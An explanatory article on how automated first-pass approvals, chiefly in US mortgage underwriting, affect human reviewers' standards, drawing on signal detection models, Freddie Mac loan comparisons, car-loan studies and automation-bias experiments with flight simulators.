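# How automated first-pass approvals change the standards of human reviewers

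## How two-stage approval works and what a reviewer's standard is

In two-stage approval, software assesses each case first and a person then gives or withholds final sign-off. Lenders use it for loan applications, some hospitals use it for scans, and programmers increasingly review code that an AI system has already passed. A first-pass approval is a favourable verdict that the software returns before any person has judged the case. The downstream reviewer is the person who sees the case next and has formal authority to reject it. People disagree about whether the approval is useful information that the reviewer ought to act on, or whether it distorts or wears down the reviewer's own judgement.

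How two-stage approval works is easiest to see in United States mortgage lending, which adopted it for millions of loans in the second half of the 1990s.

### One mortgage file

In the mid-1990s Louise Beyler of Gainesville, Georgia, applied for a mortgage to buy a $105,500 home. Beyler was self-employed and earned $19,000 a year, and the payments would take nearly 45 percent of that income. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) takes the case from a 1996 article that presented it as a success for automated underwriting, which produced an approval in three days when many lenders would have refused. Guidelines for human underwriters typically kept a borrower's total debt payments below 36 percent of income, with some discretion, according to *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*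 (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025). On Beyler's income that limit would be $570 a month, and the mortgage payments alone would be about $710.

*Subprime Markets, the Role of GSEs, and Risk-Based Pricing* (Temkin, Johnson and Levy, 2002), a report for the US housing department, describes the route that a file like this one followed. A member of the lender's staff entered the details into an automated underwriting system (AUS), software that assesses mortgage applications. The details included the borrower's credit history and savings, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and the type of property. If the system returned an "accept", the file needed no further manual underwriting. Any other result, called "refer" or "caution" depending on the system and the type of loan, sent the file to a human underwriter, who looked for circumstances that the software might have missed. For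 example, the borrower's income might have dropped because of a serious illness that was unlikely to recur.

After the software accepted a file, someone at the lender still had to verify the borrower's claims, such as employment history, and check the documents and property information. *Automated Underwriting*, a 2006 post on the blog Credit Slips, pointed out that the software's recommendation is worthless if an underwriter enters wrong data or ignores red flags. The lender also made the final decision in every case, because the software could make recommendations but could not deny an application.

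Once the loan closed, the lender could sell it. An "accept" from Freddie Mac's system meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan without analyzing it further.

### Underwriters, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Underwriters decide whether a loan is safe enough to make. According to Pafenberg (2004), in *The Single-Family Mortgage Industry in the Internet Era*, they assess the borrower's ability to make the monthly payments, the borrower's willingness to pay debts on time, and the value of the property that secures the loan. Before the 1990s, underwriters applied maximum cutoffs to a few ratios. Files that cleared every cutoff were easy to judge. For the rest, underwriters relied on experience to decide whether, say, a large down payment made up for heavy debts. Foote and colleagues note that mortgage defaults are rare, so a single underwriter was unlikely to see enough of them to learn how much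 one risk should count against another.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, many of which depend on the proceeds to make new loans. The companies pool the mortgages into securities, which they guarantee and sell to investors. According to *Mortgage Automation Threat* (Feldman, 1996), in 1996 they controlled virtually the whole market for securitised mortgages that met their standards and carried no federal insurance. Lenders tended to follow the companies' guidelines even for loans they meant to keep, because a fixed-rate loan that broke the guidelines was worth less.

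A lender that sells a loan also makes representations and warranties, which are contractual promises about the loan's quality that can force the lender to buy it back. Feldman reported that both companies agreed to waive certain financial commitments for loans that their own software had underwritten. One lender in the study by Temkin and colleagues had a limited waiver of representations and warranties for loans that its in-house system approved. An "accept" could therefore reduce the lender's financial risk as well as give it information about the borrower.

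Both companies released their systems in 1995. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector began commercial service with the nine lenders that had tested it, according to American Banker's *Freddie Rolls Out High-Tech Underwriting System*, and Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter followed within months. Loan Prospector predicted default from records of past loans, whereas early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing manual rules. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan date Desktop Underwriter's change to statistical rules to around 1997. A rule-based "accept" means only that the file passes tests the reviewer could have run by hand, while a statistical "accept" is based on thousands of loans the reviewer never saw.

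Adoption started slowly. Passmore and Sparks (1997) reported in *The Effect of Automated Underwriting on the Profitability of Mortgage Securitization* that by October 1996, 350 lenders were using Loan Prospector to score about 13,000 mortgages a month, roughly a fifth of Freddie Mac's purchases. In the first half of 1997, the two systems together still handled less than a quarter of eligible loans. Lenders complained about fees, equipment and training, and neither company would honour the other's "accept", so a lender that wanted to sell to both had to pay twice. Usage jumped in 1998, when a wave of refinancing overwhelmed underwriting departments.

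By 2002 each company's own system had already evaluated about 60 percent of the loans it bought. Pafenberg cites an industry estimate that lenders put three-quarters of all new mortgages that year through some automated system; Credit Slips gives two-thirds. Gates, Waldron and Zorn, three Freddie Mac employees, report in *Automated Underwriting* (2003) that Loan Prospector processed 40,000 loans in all of 1995 and 40,000 applications a day by late 2003, during another refinancing boom.

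### Standard and discrimination

An automated system applies an explicit threshold. In the usual design, as Passmore and Sparks describe it, the lender extends credit subject to verification if the applicant's score exceeds a preset number, and otherwise refers the file to a person or denies it. Human reviewers also have a threshold, though they rarely write it down. A reviewer's standard is how strong the evidence against a case must be before the reviewer rejects it. The terms "lenient" and "strict" are clearer than talk of "lowering standards", which can confuse readers because a reviewer who becomes more lenient demands more evidence before rejecting a case.

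Discrimination, in the statistical rather than the legal sense, is how well a reviewer tells good cases from bad ones, whatever standard the reviewer applies. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates discrimination from the standard with a simple model. Each loan file gives the reviewer an impression of how strong the evidence against it is. These impressions scatter around 0 for good loans and around a higher number, *d*, for bad loans, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The distance *d* is the reviewer's discrimination. The reviewer rejects any file whose impression exceeds a cutoff, *c*, which is the reviewer's standard.

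In an invented set of 1,000 applications, 900 borrowers would repay and 100 would default. The starting reviewer has *d* = 1.5 and *c* = 1. The lenient reviewer raises *c* to 2 and keeps *d* at 1.5. The less discriminating reviewer keeps *c* at 1, but *d* falls to 0.5.

| Reviewer | Bad loans rejected (correct) | Bad loans approved (wrong) | Good loans rejected (wrong) | Good loans approved (correct) |
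|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 69 | 31 | 143 | 757 |
| More lenient, same discrimination | 31 | 69 | 20 | 880 |
| Same standard, poorer discrimination | 31 | 69 | 143 | 757 |

An auditor who counted only the bad loans that got through could not tell the reviewers in the two lower rows apart, because each approved 69. The lenient reviewer approved 38 more bad loans but turned away 123 fewer good borrowers. Whether that is a mistake depends on what each error costs and how common bad loans are. The less discriminating reviewer approved just as many extra bad loans but turned away no fewer good borrowers.

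If the software has already screened out many bad loans, a file that reaches the reviewer is more likely to be good, so an ideal reviewer would ask for stronger evidence before rejecting it. A change of standard is therefore not in itself evidence of damage. The justified shift is the change an ideal reviewer would make on learning that the software had approved the file, and its size depends on how accurate the software is.

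Rejection rates can also be misleading. Suppose the software diverts half of the 100 bad loans and none of the good ones. The starting reviewer, with the same standard and the same ability to tell good loans from bad, now rejects about 178 files out of 950 instead of 212 out of 1,000, so the rate drops from 21 to 19 percent. To detect a real change in the reviewer, one has to compare decisions on the same files, or at least know how good the files were.

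### Three ways to place the human

"A human reviews the software's approvals" can describe quite different jobs.

Under full review, a person sees every case that the software has approved and can still reject it. All six lenders that Temkin and colleagues interviewed in 2000 kept some human check before final approval. At one of them, underwriters still looked at every application, but only briefly when the system had recommended approval, and the experienced underwriters handled only the files it had not recommended. Nineteen lenders had been invited, and the researchers warn against treating the six as representative of the industry. The interviews do show that full review can be cursory. A reviewer who confirms that a pay slip is genuine can stop a fraudulent loan but does not reassess the borrower's risk.

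Under referral-only review, people judge only the cases that the software has declined to approve. Trade-press accounts collected by Johnson and Tzur-Ilan describe lenders that ran all applications through one of the systems and then manually underwrote those it did not accept. Freddie Mac described its own product similarly in American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors*, explaining that most applications counted as acceptable risks, eligible for immediate sale, while the rest went back to the lender for a closer look. No underwriter reviews the risk of an accepted file, so an increase in bad loans among those files could not be due to underwriters becoming more lenient. The files that underwriters do see are a harder mix, and each comes with an unfavourable verdict from the software, so a rise in their rejection rate would not prove that they had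 become stricter.

Under sampling, a reviewer examines some of the approved cases, often after the money has gone out. Lenders' auditors did this as quality control, and Pafenberg notes that automated scores let them review low-scoring files more comprehensively. A rejection at this stage is too late to stop the loan, but it may lead to a demand that the lender buy it back. Auditors can use a random sample of approvals to estimate how often the software errs. Sampling low-scoring files instead may catch more bad loans but reveal little about mistakes among high-scoring ones.

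The same underwriter could do more than one of these jobs in a morning. At another of the six lenders, loan officers could immediately approve borrowers whom the scoring system rated as very low risks. An underwriter then only verified the documents and the property information in those files. For files without immediate approval, the underwriter also reviewed the appraisal, the credit report, and the borrower's income and job security.

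### Four views of what the approval does

The dispute about reviewers' judgement concerns people who actually see the approved case. There are four main accounts of what happens to them.

One explanation is that reviewers are right to defer to the software. Approval by accurate software is evidence that the case is good, and a reviewer who ignored it would make more mistakes. If this is right, reviewers' leniency should rise and fall with the software's accuracy and disappear for problems they know it cannot detect. A reviewer who learns that the system cannot detect forged pay slips, for example, should reject them as readily as before.

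The anchoring account holds that a value or verdict seen first pulls later judgements toward it. A reviewer who has read "accept" interprets the rest of the file in light of that verdict, and may show automation bias, which is relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag. To test this account, researchers can have some reviewers record their own judgement before they see the verdict and others after, then have both groups make a final decision. Both groups end up with the same information and the same stakes, so an ideal reviewer would make the same decision in either order.

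Pressure can change a reviewer's decision without changing their belief. A reviewer may think the loan is bad and sign anyway, because an override (a decision against the software's verdict) takes time, requires an explanation and leaves the reviewer to blame if it turns out wrong. A study can test for pressure by keeping the verdict fixed and changing who is held responsible for a bad loan, how many files the reviewer must clear in a day, or whether an override needs a written defence. A gap between the reviewer's private rating and signed decision would also suggest pressure.

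The erosion account holds that the harm builds up with use. Reviewers who almost never find a fault in approved cases look less closely, and those who stop working through whole files lose the skill to do it. The account therefore predicts little harm on the first day and more after months. A study could test this by following the same reviewers over time and planting bad files of known difficulty among the approved ones. Some test files should carry no verdict from the software, because reviewers who have lost skill, and not merely learned to trust the software, will do worse on those too.

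More than one explanation can be true of the same reviewer, and ordinary lending records make it hard to tell them apart. A loan file contains the software's recommendation, the signed decision and, years later, whether the borrower paid, but seldom what the underwriter thought before seeing the software's "accept".

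## The view that deferring to the machine is justified

One can argue for deference by calculating how large a shift in reviewers' standards is justified, without knowing what any underwriter was thinking. The calculation assumes that an ideal reviewer wants to minimize the total cost of mistakes.

### The rule for an ideal reviewer

A reviewer can make two mistakes: rejecting a good case and approving a bad one. Rejection is the better choice when

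*probability that the case is bad × cost of a missed bad case > probability that it is good × cost of a wrong rejection.*

The probabilities depend on how common bad cases are among those that reach the reviewer and on what the reviewer finds in this one. Statisticians measure the strength of a finding by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it turns up in bad cases than in good ones. If unexplained cash deposits appear in 6 percent of bad loan files and 2 percent of good ones, their likelihood ratio is 3. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is bad, given the evidence, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Putting that into the inequality and rearranging gives the rule:

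*reject when the likelihood ratio > (odds that the case is good) × (cost of a wrong rejection ÷ cost of a missed bad case).*

The right-hand side is the reviewer's standard, written as a number.

Suppose that 5 percent of loan applications are bad, so the odds that an application is good are 19 to 1, and that approving a bad loan costs 19 times as much as rejecting a good one. The two ratios cancel, so a reviewer working without software should use a threshold of 1 (19 × 1/19) and reject any application in which the evidence points even slightly towards a bad loan.

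If software passes 95 percent of good loans and 20 percent of bad ones, then out of 10,000 applications, 9,025 good loans and 100 bad ones reach the reviewer. Only 1.1 percent of these files are bad, so the odds that a file is good are about 90 to 1, and the threshold rises to 4.75. This is the pass ratio, 95 divided by 20, which is how many times more often the software passes a good loan than a bad one. The pass ratio is the justified shift in the threshold, and it does not depend on the costs or on how common bad loans are.

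In the signal detection model, a reviewer with a discrimination of 1.5 would move the cutoff from 0.75 to 1.79. The table compares three ways of handling the 9,125 files that the software passed, with losses measured in units of one wrong rejection.

| Reviewer's policy | Bad loans caught, of 100 | Good loans rejected, of 9,025 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the threshold at 1 | 77 | 2,045 | about 2,480 |
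| Raise the threshold to 4.75 | 39 | 332 | about 1,500 |
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 1,900 |

The ideal reviewer now catches about 39 percent of the bad loans that arrive, where the old standard would have caught 77 percent, but wrongly rejects only 3.7 percent of good loans, down from 22.7 percent. Together, the software and the reviewer stop about 88 percent of all bad loans, whereas the reviewer alone would have stopped 77 percent. An auditor could still see the reviewer's lower catch rate as a loss of vigilance. In this example, a reviewer who kept the old standard would do more harm than one who approved every file unread.

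Reviewers with poorer discrimination should defer more. With a discrimination of 0.5, the same threshold of 4.75 puts the cutoff at 3.37. The reviewer then catches only about 2 in every 1,000 bad loans that arrive, because they almost never see evidence strong enough to outweigh the software's approval.

### Evidence that the reviewer shares with the software

A shift of 4.75 is right only if the reviewer's errors and the software's errors are independent, given whether the loan is good or bad. The bad loans that the software passes must look just as suspicious to the reviewer as the bad loans it stops, and the same must be true of good loans. In practice, the reviewer and the software often work from the same file, so their errors may not be independent.

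A reviewer who defers to the software can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the software bases its verdict entirely on the credit report, which the reviewer has already read and weighed properly. The "accept" then adds nothing, and the threshold should stay at 1. Say the credit report favours a good loan by a factor of 4.75, and the reviewer then notices a pay-slip oddity that is 10 times more common in bad files. The combined likelihood ratio is 10 divided by 4.75, or about 2.1, so the reviewer should reject the loan. A reviewer who also raises the threshold to 4.75 because of the "accept" counts the credit report twice and wrongly approves the loan. The reviewer could instead leave the credit report to the software and judge only the pay slip against the threshold of 4.75, which would correctly lead to rejection because 10 exceeds 4.75.

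When both stages use the same data, they can also miss the same bad loans. Suppose that 50 of the 100 bad loans that got past the software did so because of false income figures, and that these 50 look like good loans to the reviewer too. At the same cutoff, the reviewer catches 21 of the 100 instead of 39, and the two stages together stop 84 percent of bad loans. If all 100 had got past the software because of false income figures, the reviewer would catch about 4.

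How much deference is justified depends on how the verdict was produced. Underwriters who had already applied the manual rules had little reason to change their standard after an "accept" from the early, rule-based Desktop Underwriter, and more reason to do so after an "accept" from a statistical system.

### Freddie Mac's underwriters against its software

Freddie Mac compared its underwriters with its statistical models on the same loans, as John Straka described in a 2000 article that Foote and colleagues summarise. In 1995 it bought about 1,000 mortgages, made in 1993 and 1994, from a major lender as part of an affordable-housing initiative. Its quality-control staff concluded that the loans fell outside the company's guidelines. The company then scored 700 of them in a few hours with a one-page scorecard, the Gold Measure Worksheet. Underwriters took six months to re-evaluate all 1,000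 by hand. Each method rated about half of the loans good enough to buy, but they chose substantially different halves.

The worksheet adds and subtracts "risk units" and accepts a loan with 15 or fewer. Foote and colleagues tried it on hypothetical borrowers, each with a loan for 90 percent of the house's value. A borrower with a credit score above 790 passes with 14 units, even though debt payments take more than half of their income. A borrower with a score of 640 fails with 17 units, even though payments take less than a third.

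Over the first three years, loans the worksheet rejected went into foreclosure almost three times as often as loans it accepted, and fell 30 days behind nine times as often. Loans the underwriters rejected performed almost exactly like those they approved. Straka concluded that the six-month review had done "not much better (if better) than flipping coins".

In 2002 Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn published a further comparison on the same set of mortgages, using the 1995 and 2000 versions of Loan Prospector. They expressed each group's 90-day delinquency rate relative to the average for the whole sample. The relative rate was 1.04 for loans the underwriters accepted and 0.96 for loans they rejected, so the rejected loans did very slightly better.

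| Who judged the loans | Share accepted | Relative delinquency of accepted loans | Share of delinquent loans accepted | Share of other loans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters | 52% | 1.04 | 54% | 51% |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 45% | 0.21 | 9% | 49% |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | 87% | 0.70 | 61% | 90% |

The last two columns follow from the published shares and rates and from a footnote by Gates and colleagues, which implies that about one in ten loans became 90 days delinquent.

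The loans on which the underwriters and the software disagreed matter most for a downstream reviewer. The 1995 version accepted loans that the underwriters rejected in 21 percent of the sample. Gates and colleagues report that these loans fell delinquent at 0.21 times the average rate, the same as loans that both had accepted. Reviewers with the underwriters' judgement would therefore have rejected nearly half of the loans that the software accepted, and done no better than by picking them at random. Under the rule above, reviewers who cannot tell good files from bad should approve everything that such software passes.

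The underwriters may have been strict about the wrong things. Traditional guidelines relied heavily on the ratio of debt payments to income, but Foote and colleagues point out that this ratio predicts default only weakly. People tend to default after a shock such as losing a job, which can wipe out the income they need to make even modest payments. If that is right, Louise Beyler's ratio of 45 percent was a poor reason to refuse her a mortgage, and the lender that relied on the software was correcting an old mistake.

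### Rising accept rates

As its Loan Prospector software improved, Freddie Mac made it accept more loans. Gates and colleagues ran successive versions on the same applications from 2002, so any difference in acceptance rates came from the software. The 1995 version accepted 51.8 percent of applications from low- and moderate-income households, and the 2002 version accepted 83.4 percent.

According to a report sponsored by the Freddie Mac Foundation and quoted in the trade newsletter Inside Mortgage Finance, better prediction allows "risk managers to set a more lenient risk standard" while overall risk stays constant. The sample of 1,000 partly supports this. The 2000 version accepted far more loans than the underwriters did, and the loans it accepted had a lower delinquency rate. But because it accepted so many more loans, it also let through 61 percent of the loans that went bad, compared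 with 54 percent for the underwriters.

Higher accept rates also change how much a reviewer should defer. In this sample, the pass ratio was about 5 for the 1995 version and about 1.5 for the 2000 version. Gates and colleagues describe the later version as the better predictor. Its rejections were more informative, since the loans it turned down went bad at about three times the average rate, but its acceptances were much weaker evidence. A reviewer who had learned in 1995 how far to trust an "accept" should have become stricter again by 2000.

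### Reasons for caution about the comparison

Gates and Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, which had a commercial interest in the software and a legal interest in the findings. Inside Mortgage Finance reported that the 2002 study could prove pivotal for new class-action lawsuits against Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae. Outsiders could not repeat the work because the loan records and the software were proprietary. Nothing suggests that anyone altered the delinquency figures, but the company would have had less reason to publish the comparison if its software had done worse.

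Better prediction was only one reason for looser terms. In an interview for Duke University (2021), Gates recalled both coming to believe, as the research progressed, that 20 percent down payments were no longer necessary and facing strong competitive pressures in the market at the time.

The sample probably makes the underwriters look worse than they were. All the loans came from one programme at one lender, whose own underwriters had already approved them, so the bad risks that people catch most easily were gone. Freddie Mac's underwriters had to find what other underwriters had missed, presumably using similar methods. This is the shared-data problem with people at both stages. A fairer comparison would have included the applications that the lender rejected.

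The timing was also favourable. Freddie Mac tracked the loans to mid-2001, a period when the US economy mostly grew and house prices mostly rose. It also finished the 2000 version when these loans already had several years of repayment history, so that version's result is less of a forecast than the 1995 version's.

After the housing crash, Straka (2012) argued in *Where Business Models Worked, and Didn't, and Are Most Needed Now* that credit-scoring models had continued to rank borrowers reasonably well, though they separated good risks from bad less sharply than before, especially in the states where house prices fell most. Forecasts of how many borrowers would default did much worse, and some default models for subprime loans failed as lending changed. The piece appeared on the blog of Experian, a company that sells credit scores, but its distinction between ranking borrowers and forecasting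 the number of defaults is important for reviewers. Suppose the software in the worked example still passes 95 percent of good loans and 20 percent of bad ones, but the share of bad applications rises from 5 to 15 percent. The software separates good loans from bad as well as before, but the right threshold for a file it has passed falls from 4.75 to 1.4, so a reviewer who stays at 4.75 is now far too lenient.

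A randomised experiment avoids some of these problems. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied a car lender that randomly assigned applications to software or human underwriters. The sample was 140,000 applications, according to their 2020 working paper. The software's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. People did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones. This counts against the common idea that software should handle routine cases and leave the hard ones to people.

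Both studies compared people with software, but neither gave reviewers the software's approval and measured how they responded. The studies support the claim that deferring would often have been right, but they cannot show whether real reviewers defer by the right amount. In some experiments, people have given good advice too little weight.

### Longhofer on overrides

Some defenders of automated underwriting think it is wrong to describe the process as deference. In the Boston Fed article *Mortgage Scoring and the Myth of Overrides*, the economist Stanley Longhofer argued that "override" is a misnomer in mortgage lending because the software makes no decision for anyone to override. The article also appeared in the Chicago Fed's *Perspectives on Credit Scoring and Fair Mortgage Lending* (2002).

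Longhofer describes underwriting, with or without a computer, as sorting applications into Yes, No and Maybe. Lenders approve almost every Yes, and usually reject one only because the facts have changed, such as when the applicant has just lost a job. The No group is small, since people with hopeless applications seldom complete them, and lenders generally review even those a second time. Everything else is a Maybe, which a person has to judge. Scoring software weighs combinations of ordinary risks better than people do, so it moves many Maybes into the Yes group and leaves underwriters more time for the unusual files. An underwriter who approves one of the remaining Maybes is deciding a case that the software left undecided, not overriding it. Longhofer contrasts this with credit cards, where a lender may rely on a single score and a cutoff, and where lending to someone below the cutoff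 is an override.

This is a good description of referral-only review. It also corrects the common mistake of comparing today's approvals with the old written guidelines, which overstates how much has changed. Lenders had always approved many applicants who fell short of those guidelines, so their actual standard was more lenient.

The argument is weaker for files the software has accepted. If lenders approve nearly every Yes, the software has in effect decided those cases, whatever the manual calls its output. An underwriter who refuses to sign a Yes because they think it is a bad risk is overriding that decision. Longhofer also concedes that lenders may be too unwilling to reverse the software's conclusions, because a subjective review takes effort and because the companies that buy mortgages might not want a loan the software had originally "rejected". Neither reason concerns whether the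 software is right about the borrower.

### Rossi's criticism

Clifford Rossi worked at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the 1990s and later held senior risk positions at several large lenders. In an American Banker column after the housing crash, Rossi accepted that automated systems could rank borrowers by risk and treat them more consistently, but blamed what the industry did once it felt comfortable with them. Companies kept adjusting the level of acceptable risk, and each adjustment let them process more loans quickly. Because mortgages were much alike, lenders competed on service, of which speed was a large part.

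Lenders then made the checks that accompanied the score less thorough. They reserved full appraisals for loans with riskier scores and used streamlined ones, some based on statistical models, for the rest. Borrowers with good credit and enough collateral could also go through a more limited check of their income, assets and employment. Rossi argued that models only as good as the last several years of data had replaced human processes and controls that had worked for decades.

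A serious objection to the worked example is that it keeps the reviewer's discrimination at 1.5 after the software arrives. A full appraisal and a careful check of income can reveal things that a credit score cannot. If an "accept" becomes a reason not to collect that evidence, the reviewer's discrimination falls. At 0.5, as the example showed, even an ideal reviewer catches almost nothing, and the two stages together stop barely more than the 80 percent of bad loans that the software stops alone. Each decision to defer might be correct given the evidence left in the file, even though the process as a whole got worse.

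Rossi's column is an insider's recollection and offers no data. Rossi also puts much of the blame on competition and poor self-restraint, and says the technology itself had held great promise. Mortgage Guaranty Insurance Corp., then the largest private mortgage insurer, had similar worries and partly attributed rising delinquencies to the two companies' systems, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *GSE Underwriting Blamed for Weakening Credit Performance, Called Intrusive*. The insurer had to pay when such loans failed, so it had good reason to watch them closely but also an obvious interest in blaming someone else.

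### Car loans after the COVID-19 shock

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compares automated and human underwriting of US car loans before and after the start of the pandemic, when conditions suddenly stopped resembling the data behind the models. Lenders do not normally assign borrowers to people or software at random, so Khoei looked for credit scores at which the chance of an automated decision jumps. It jumped at 720 at Nissan's finance company, and at 660 and 700 at Volkswagen's. Borrowers just above and just below these scores should be much alike, apart from their chance of an automated decision.

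Khoei found no significant difference in default rates between the two methods before the pandemic. Afterwards, the default rate on automated loans rose relative to that on the other loans by 3.6 percentage points at 12 months, 9.1 at 24 months and 14.3 at 36 months.

The direction of that result is more credible than its size. An increase of 14.3 points is surprisingly large when only 2.7 percent of all the loans in the sample defaulted within 36 months. In Khoei's main model, crossing one of the credit scores changed the chance of an automated decision by only about 6 to 8 points, so the estimate scales up a difference in defaults of less than one point between the two sides. Its margin of error runs from roughly 2.5 to 26 points. In a broader comparison of about 4.5 million loans, 36-month default rates rose by 2.6 points more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that used both methods.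 The extra defaults were concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the value of the car.

Khoei's explanation is that human underwriters tightened their terms and the software could not. Relief programmes had temporarily raised people's credit scores, and an underwriter could discount those scores or worry about an applicant whose industry was about to lay people off. The loan records partly fit this explanation, because automated loans became larger relative to the value of the car than human-approved ones, but they do not show what the underwriters were thinking. The July 2025 version of *When Models Fail* reported that automated underwriting had outperformed people before the pandemic and that loan terms had not changed significantly after it. The September version reversed both findings.

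The analysts in this study judged applications that the software had referred to them, and they could not fully see how it had assessed each one. Nobody reviewed the applications it accepted, so the results cannot show that a downstream reviewer would have caught the bad loans among them. They do show how hard it is to apply the justified shift. The ideal reviewer needs to know how often the software passes bad loans now, but lenders learn this only when borrowers start to default, a year or more later. Hiring and training people also takes time. Khoei estimates that the share of automated decisions fell by only 2.6 percentage points after the shock, and cites a shortage of experienced underwriters.

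The gap narrowed later, probably as lenders updated their models with data from the pandemic. To defer by exactly the right amount, reviewers would have had to become stricter in 2020 and more lenient again within about three years, each time before the default figures could show the need.

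## The view that the machine's verdict anchors the reviewer

People who hold the anchoring view argue that a reviewer who has seen the machine's "accept" looks for different things, stops looking sooner and interprets ambiguous details more favourably. They doubt that reviewers can treat the verdict as just one more piece of evidence. They expect the effect even in a conscientious reviewer with nothing to gain by agreeing.

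### How a verdict could change a judgement

Anchoring, in the narrow sense, is the pull of a previously seen value on an estimate. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 percent among those who saw 65. The wheel carried no information about Africa, so an ideal judge would have ignored it. An "accept" from decent software does carry information, so it is much harder to prove that a reviewer has given it too much weight.

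A reviewer may also use the verdict as a shortcut, which affects how much evidence they read rather than how they interpret it. For example, an underwriter who would normally compare the pay slips with the bank statements may see "accept" and never open the statements.

Reviewers can also miss problems without deciding to skip a step. People who use software that flags problems learn to look where the flags are. An underwriter who works carefully through three flagged items may miss an unflagged forged pay slip, even while trying to review the whole file.

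In the earlier example of 9,125 loans that the software had passed, skipping part of the search costs more than anchoring. The ideal reviewer catches about 39 of the 100 bad loans and wrongly rejects 332 good ones. If anchoring makes every file look half a standard deviation better than it should, the reviewer becomes too lenient, catching only about 22 bad loans but wrongly rejecting just 100 good ones. If the reviewer instead skips part of the search, so that discrimination falls from 1.5 to 1.0 at the same cutoff, they also catch about 22 bad loans but still wrongly reject 332 good ones. The total cost of mistakes rises from about 1,500 for the ideal reviewer to about 1,590 for the anchored reviewer and 1,820 for the one who skips part of the search.

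### Errors of commission and omission

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, divided the bias into two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, either without checking it or despite contrary information, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the automation did not report it.

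A wrong approval can lead to an error of commission or an error of omission. An underwriter who sees that the pay slips do not match, but signs because the screen reads "accept", makes an error of commission. One who never notices the mismatch because the software raised no flag makes something closer to an error of omission. Many of the classic experiments test for commission by giving a false prompt to act, such as a warning to shut down an engine, and for omission by giving no alert. An "accept" falls between the two because it is an explicit verdict, like the warning, but it indicates that nothing needs stopping, as the absence of an alert does.

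### The flight simulator experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who did the same job without one. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of the students also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

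Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

In the NASA report, students with the aid did better over all 100 events, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events right, but about 6 fewer of the twelve on which the aid failed. In the abstract of the published paper, Skitka and colleagues report that people without the aid outperformed people with it, which is true of those twelve events but not of the full 100. Attention went to the losses, which Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics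 Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) cited as grounds for alarm about automation's "seductively comforting displays".

The students sometimes clearly relied on the aid too much. The gauges were always right, so a student who had read one had no good reason to follow the aid against it. Not reading the gauge is easier to defend, because the aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly and checking it took attention that students also needed for the joystick. But the aided students tracked the target no better than the others, so skipping checks brought no visible benefit there. They also underrated the aid, estimating on average that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent, so an inflated view of the aid doesn't explain their reliance on it.

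Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. This could mean that distrust protected them, or equally that the students who checked the gauges caught more of the aid's mistakes.

Professional pilots made similar errors. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false engine-fire warning that the other instruments did not support. Pilots shut the engine down anyway, and some later remembered signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. More experienced pilots were more likely to miss events that the automation had failed to report.

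In a later experiment in Skitka's report, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. They missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, and neither a partner nor a prompt to verify made a significant difference. Telling students that they must check every instruction did not significantly reduce the number of wrong ones they followed. Explaining automation bias to them reduced that number from 3.84 out of six under the ordinary training to 2.59, but did not affect how many events they missed.

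In this work, the unannounced events are more relevant to a downstream reviewer than the wrong instructions. The wrong instructions prompted people to act, as a false alarm does, whereas a bad loan marked "accept" is a problem the software failed to report.

### Failing to look, or discounting what one sees

People who follow a wrong instruction may have missed the contrary evidence, or seen it and given it too little weight. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities by showing people the evidence. Seventy students read 18 versions of a story in which an aircraft's computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated that the other engine was failing. The versions varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges, and in each one the students chose which engine to shut down.

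The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they divided about evenly. Some leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, but the group as a whole did not discount evidence because it came from a gauge. Skitka concluded that the errors in the simulator came mainly from failing to look.

The simulator students had to find the contrary evidence while doing other things, whereas the scenario students were given it along with its exact reliability. Underwriters are usually in the same position as the simulator students, since a file doesn't state how likely the pay slips are to reveal a problem.

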